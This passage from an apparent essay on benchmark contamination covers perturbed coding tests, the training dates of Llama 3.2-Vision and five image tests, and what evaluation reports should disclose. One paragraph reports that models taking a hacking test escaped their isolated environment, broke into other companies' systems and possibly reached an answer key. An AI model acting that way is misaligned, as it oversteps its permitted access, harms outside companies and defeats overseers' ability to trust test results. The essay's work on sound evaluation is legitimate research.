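The main weakness of generated charts is that the template stays the same. A developer who knows it can train a model on millions of similar charts. The score will then be accurate for that kind of chart but may be much too high for charts in general. Generated charts also tend to look cleaner than scanned charts or photographs of a screen.

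Coding tests give an idea of how large this effect can be. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. In a replication for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on the changed tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

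Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes, such as new names, numbers or irrelevant details, before the test and reporting scores on the original and changed items with margins of error. For the bar charts, a tester could also change the fonts, colours and layout, and include some hand-drawn charts.

New items don't help if the model can reach the answers. The answers to generated items won't be on the web, but they may be in a file on the test machine. In July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into other companies' systems. OpenAI and outside investigators disagree about whether the models reached an answer key during the break-in. Angulo and colleagues therefore want testers to record, for each run, what the model could access and whether anyone reviewed what it did.

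### Five tests of Llama 3.2-Vision

To apply all this to a real model, a tester first needs the dates of its parts.

| Part of Llama 3.2-Vision | Latest date of its data |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | Not published |
| Image-text pairs for the adapter | December 2023 (reported) |
| Language backbone, Llama 3.1 | December 2023 (reported), with knowledge of news last dropping in March or September 2023, depending on size |
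| Post-training | Not published, but almost certainly includes synthetic text from 2024 |

Nothing from after the model's release on 25 September 2024 can be in the released weights, so that is the safest date for ruling out contamination. The model may or may not have been trained on material from between January and September 2024.

The next table compares these dates with five tests. The last two are safety tests.

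| Test | Date of the images | Test published | Could the model have trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | Mostly old archive documents | 2020 | Yes, at every stage |
| LiveVQA | April 2024 to May 2025 | 2025 | Not on the questions, but possibly on the earlier images |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Not stated | January 2025 | Not on the published questions, but possibly on some images |
| MLLMGuard | Not stated, some from social media | June 2024 | Possibly, in post-training |
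| EviSafe | Not stated, from existing safety datasets | 2026 | Not on the new parts, but possibly on the source records |

The 11B model's 88.4% on DocVQA may partly reflect training on similar documents or memorization, so it is best treated as an upper estimate of how well the model reads unfamiliar documents. A tester could get a better estimate by writing new documents with invented names and figures.

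The tester should divide LiveVQA's items at 25 September 2024. The model can't have memorized anything about the later items, but it also can't have learned the names of new people, places and products. A low score on those items would therefore be a poor measure of its visual ability, especially because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions. The 90B model scored 5.52% (±0.86 points) on Scale AI's April 2025 leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. The questions came out about four months after the model, so it can't have trained on the published versions. Even if some came from older textbooks, memory could have added at most 5.52 points. The result is good evidence that the model couldn't answer most questions of this kind. It doesn't measure vision separately, because only some of the questions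 include images.

MLLMGuard came out after the model's reported cutoff but three months before the model's release. Meta added safety data during post-training and doesn't say when it collected that data. A good score could therefore mean that the model is safe in general or that it was trained on MLLMGuard's requests. To tell which, a tester could reword the requests and compare the drop in the model's score with the drop for LLaVA-1.5, which was released before MLLMGuard.

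EviSafe is more than a year newer than the model, but Li and Liu built it from records in public safety datasets. To know whether the model could have seen a record, the tester would have to trace it to its source and find out when that source appeared. The altered scenarios are more likely to be new, and they also show whether the model's warnings depend on the danger.

### What an evaluation report should state

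Few reports contain enough information for this kind of analysis. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine system cards, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. Only 5% of the 38 documents in the final count fully reported how test items in the training data were handled, and none addressed all five ways of getting an answer. These figures are approximate because the coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document.

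The same researchers propose a short disclosure form in which "unknown" is a valid entry. This is sensible, because an outside tester often can't find out what a commercial model trained on. The form doesn't cover multimodal contamination, however. For an image test, the report should give:

- the last training date of the vision encoder, the image-text pairs, the language backbone and the post-training data, along with the model's release date;
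- the date when each item's image, question and answer first became public, and how the tester established it;
- separate scores for items from before the reported cutoff, between the cutoff and release, and after release, with the number of items in each group;
- who has had access to private items, including funders and the providers of any models tested earlier;
- the version of the test, the date of the run and, for generated items, the random seed;
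- which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had, and whether anyone checked the record of the run for answers it had found;
- results without the images, with changed images, and for an older model on the same items;
- for a refusal test, the share of images in which the model recognized what mattered.
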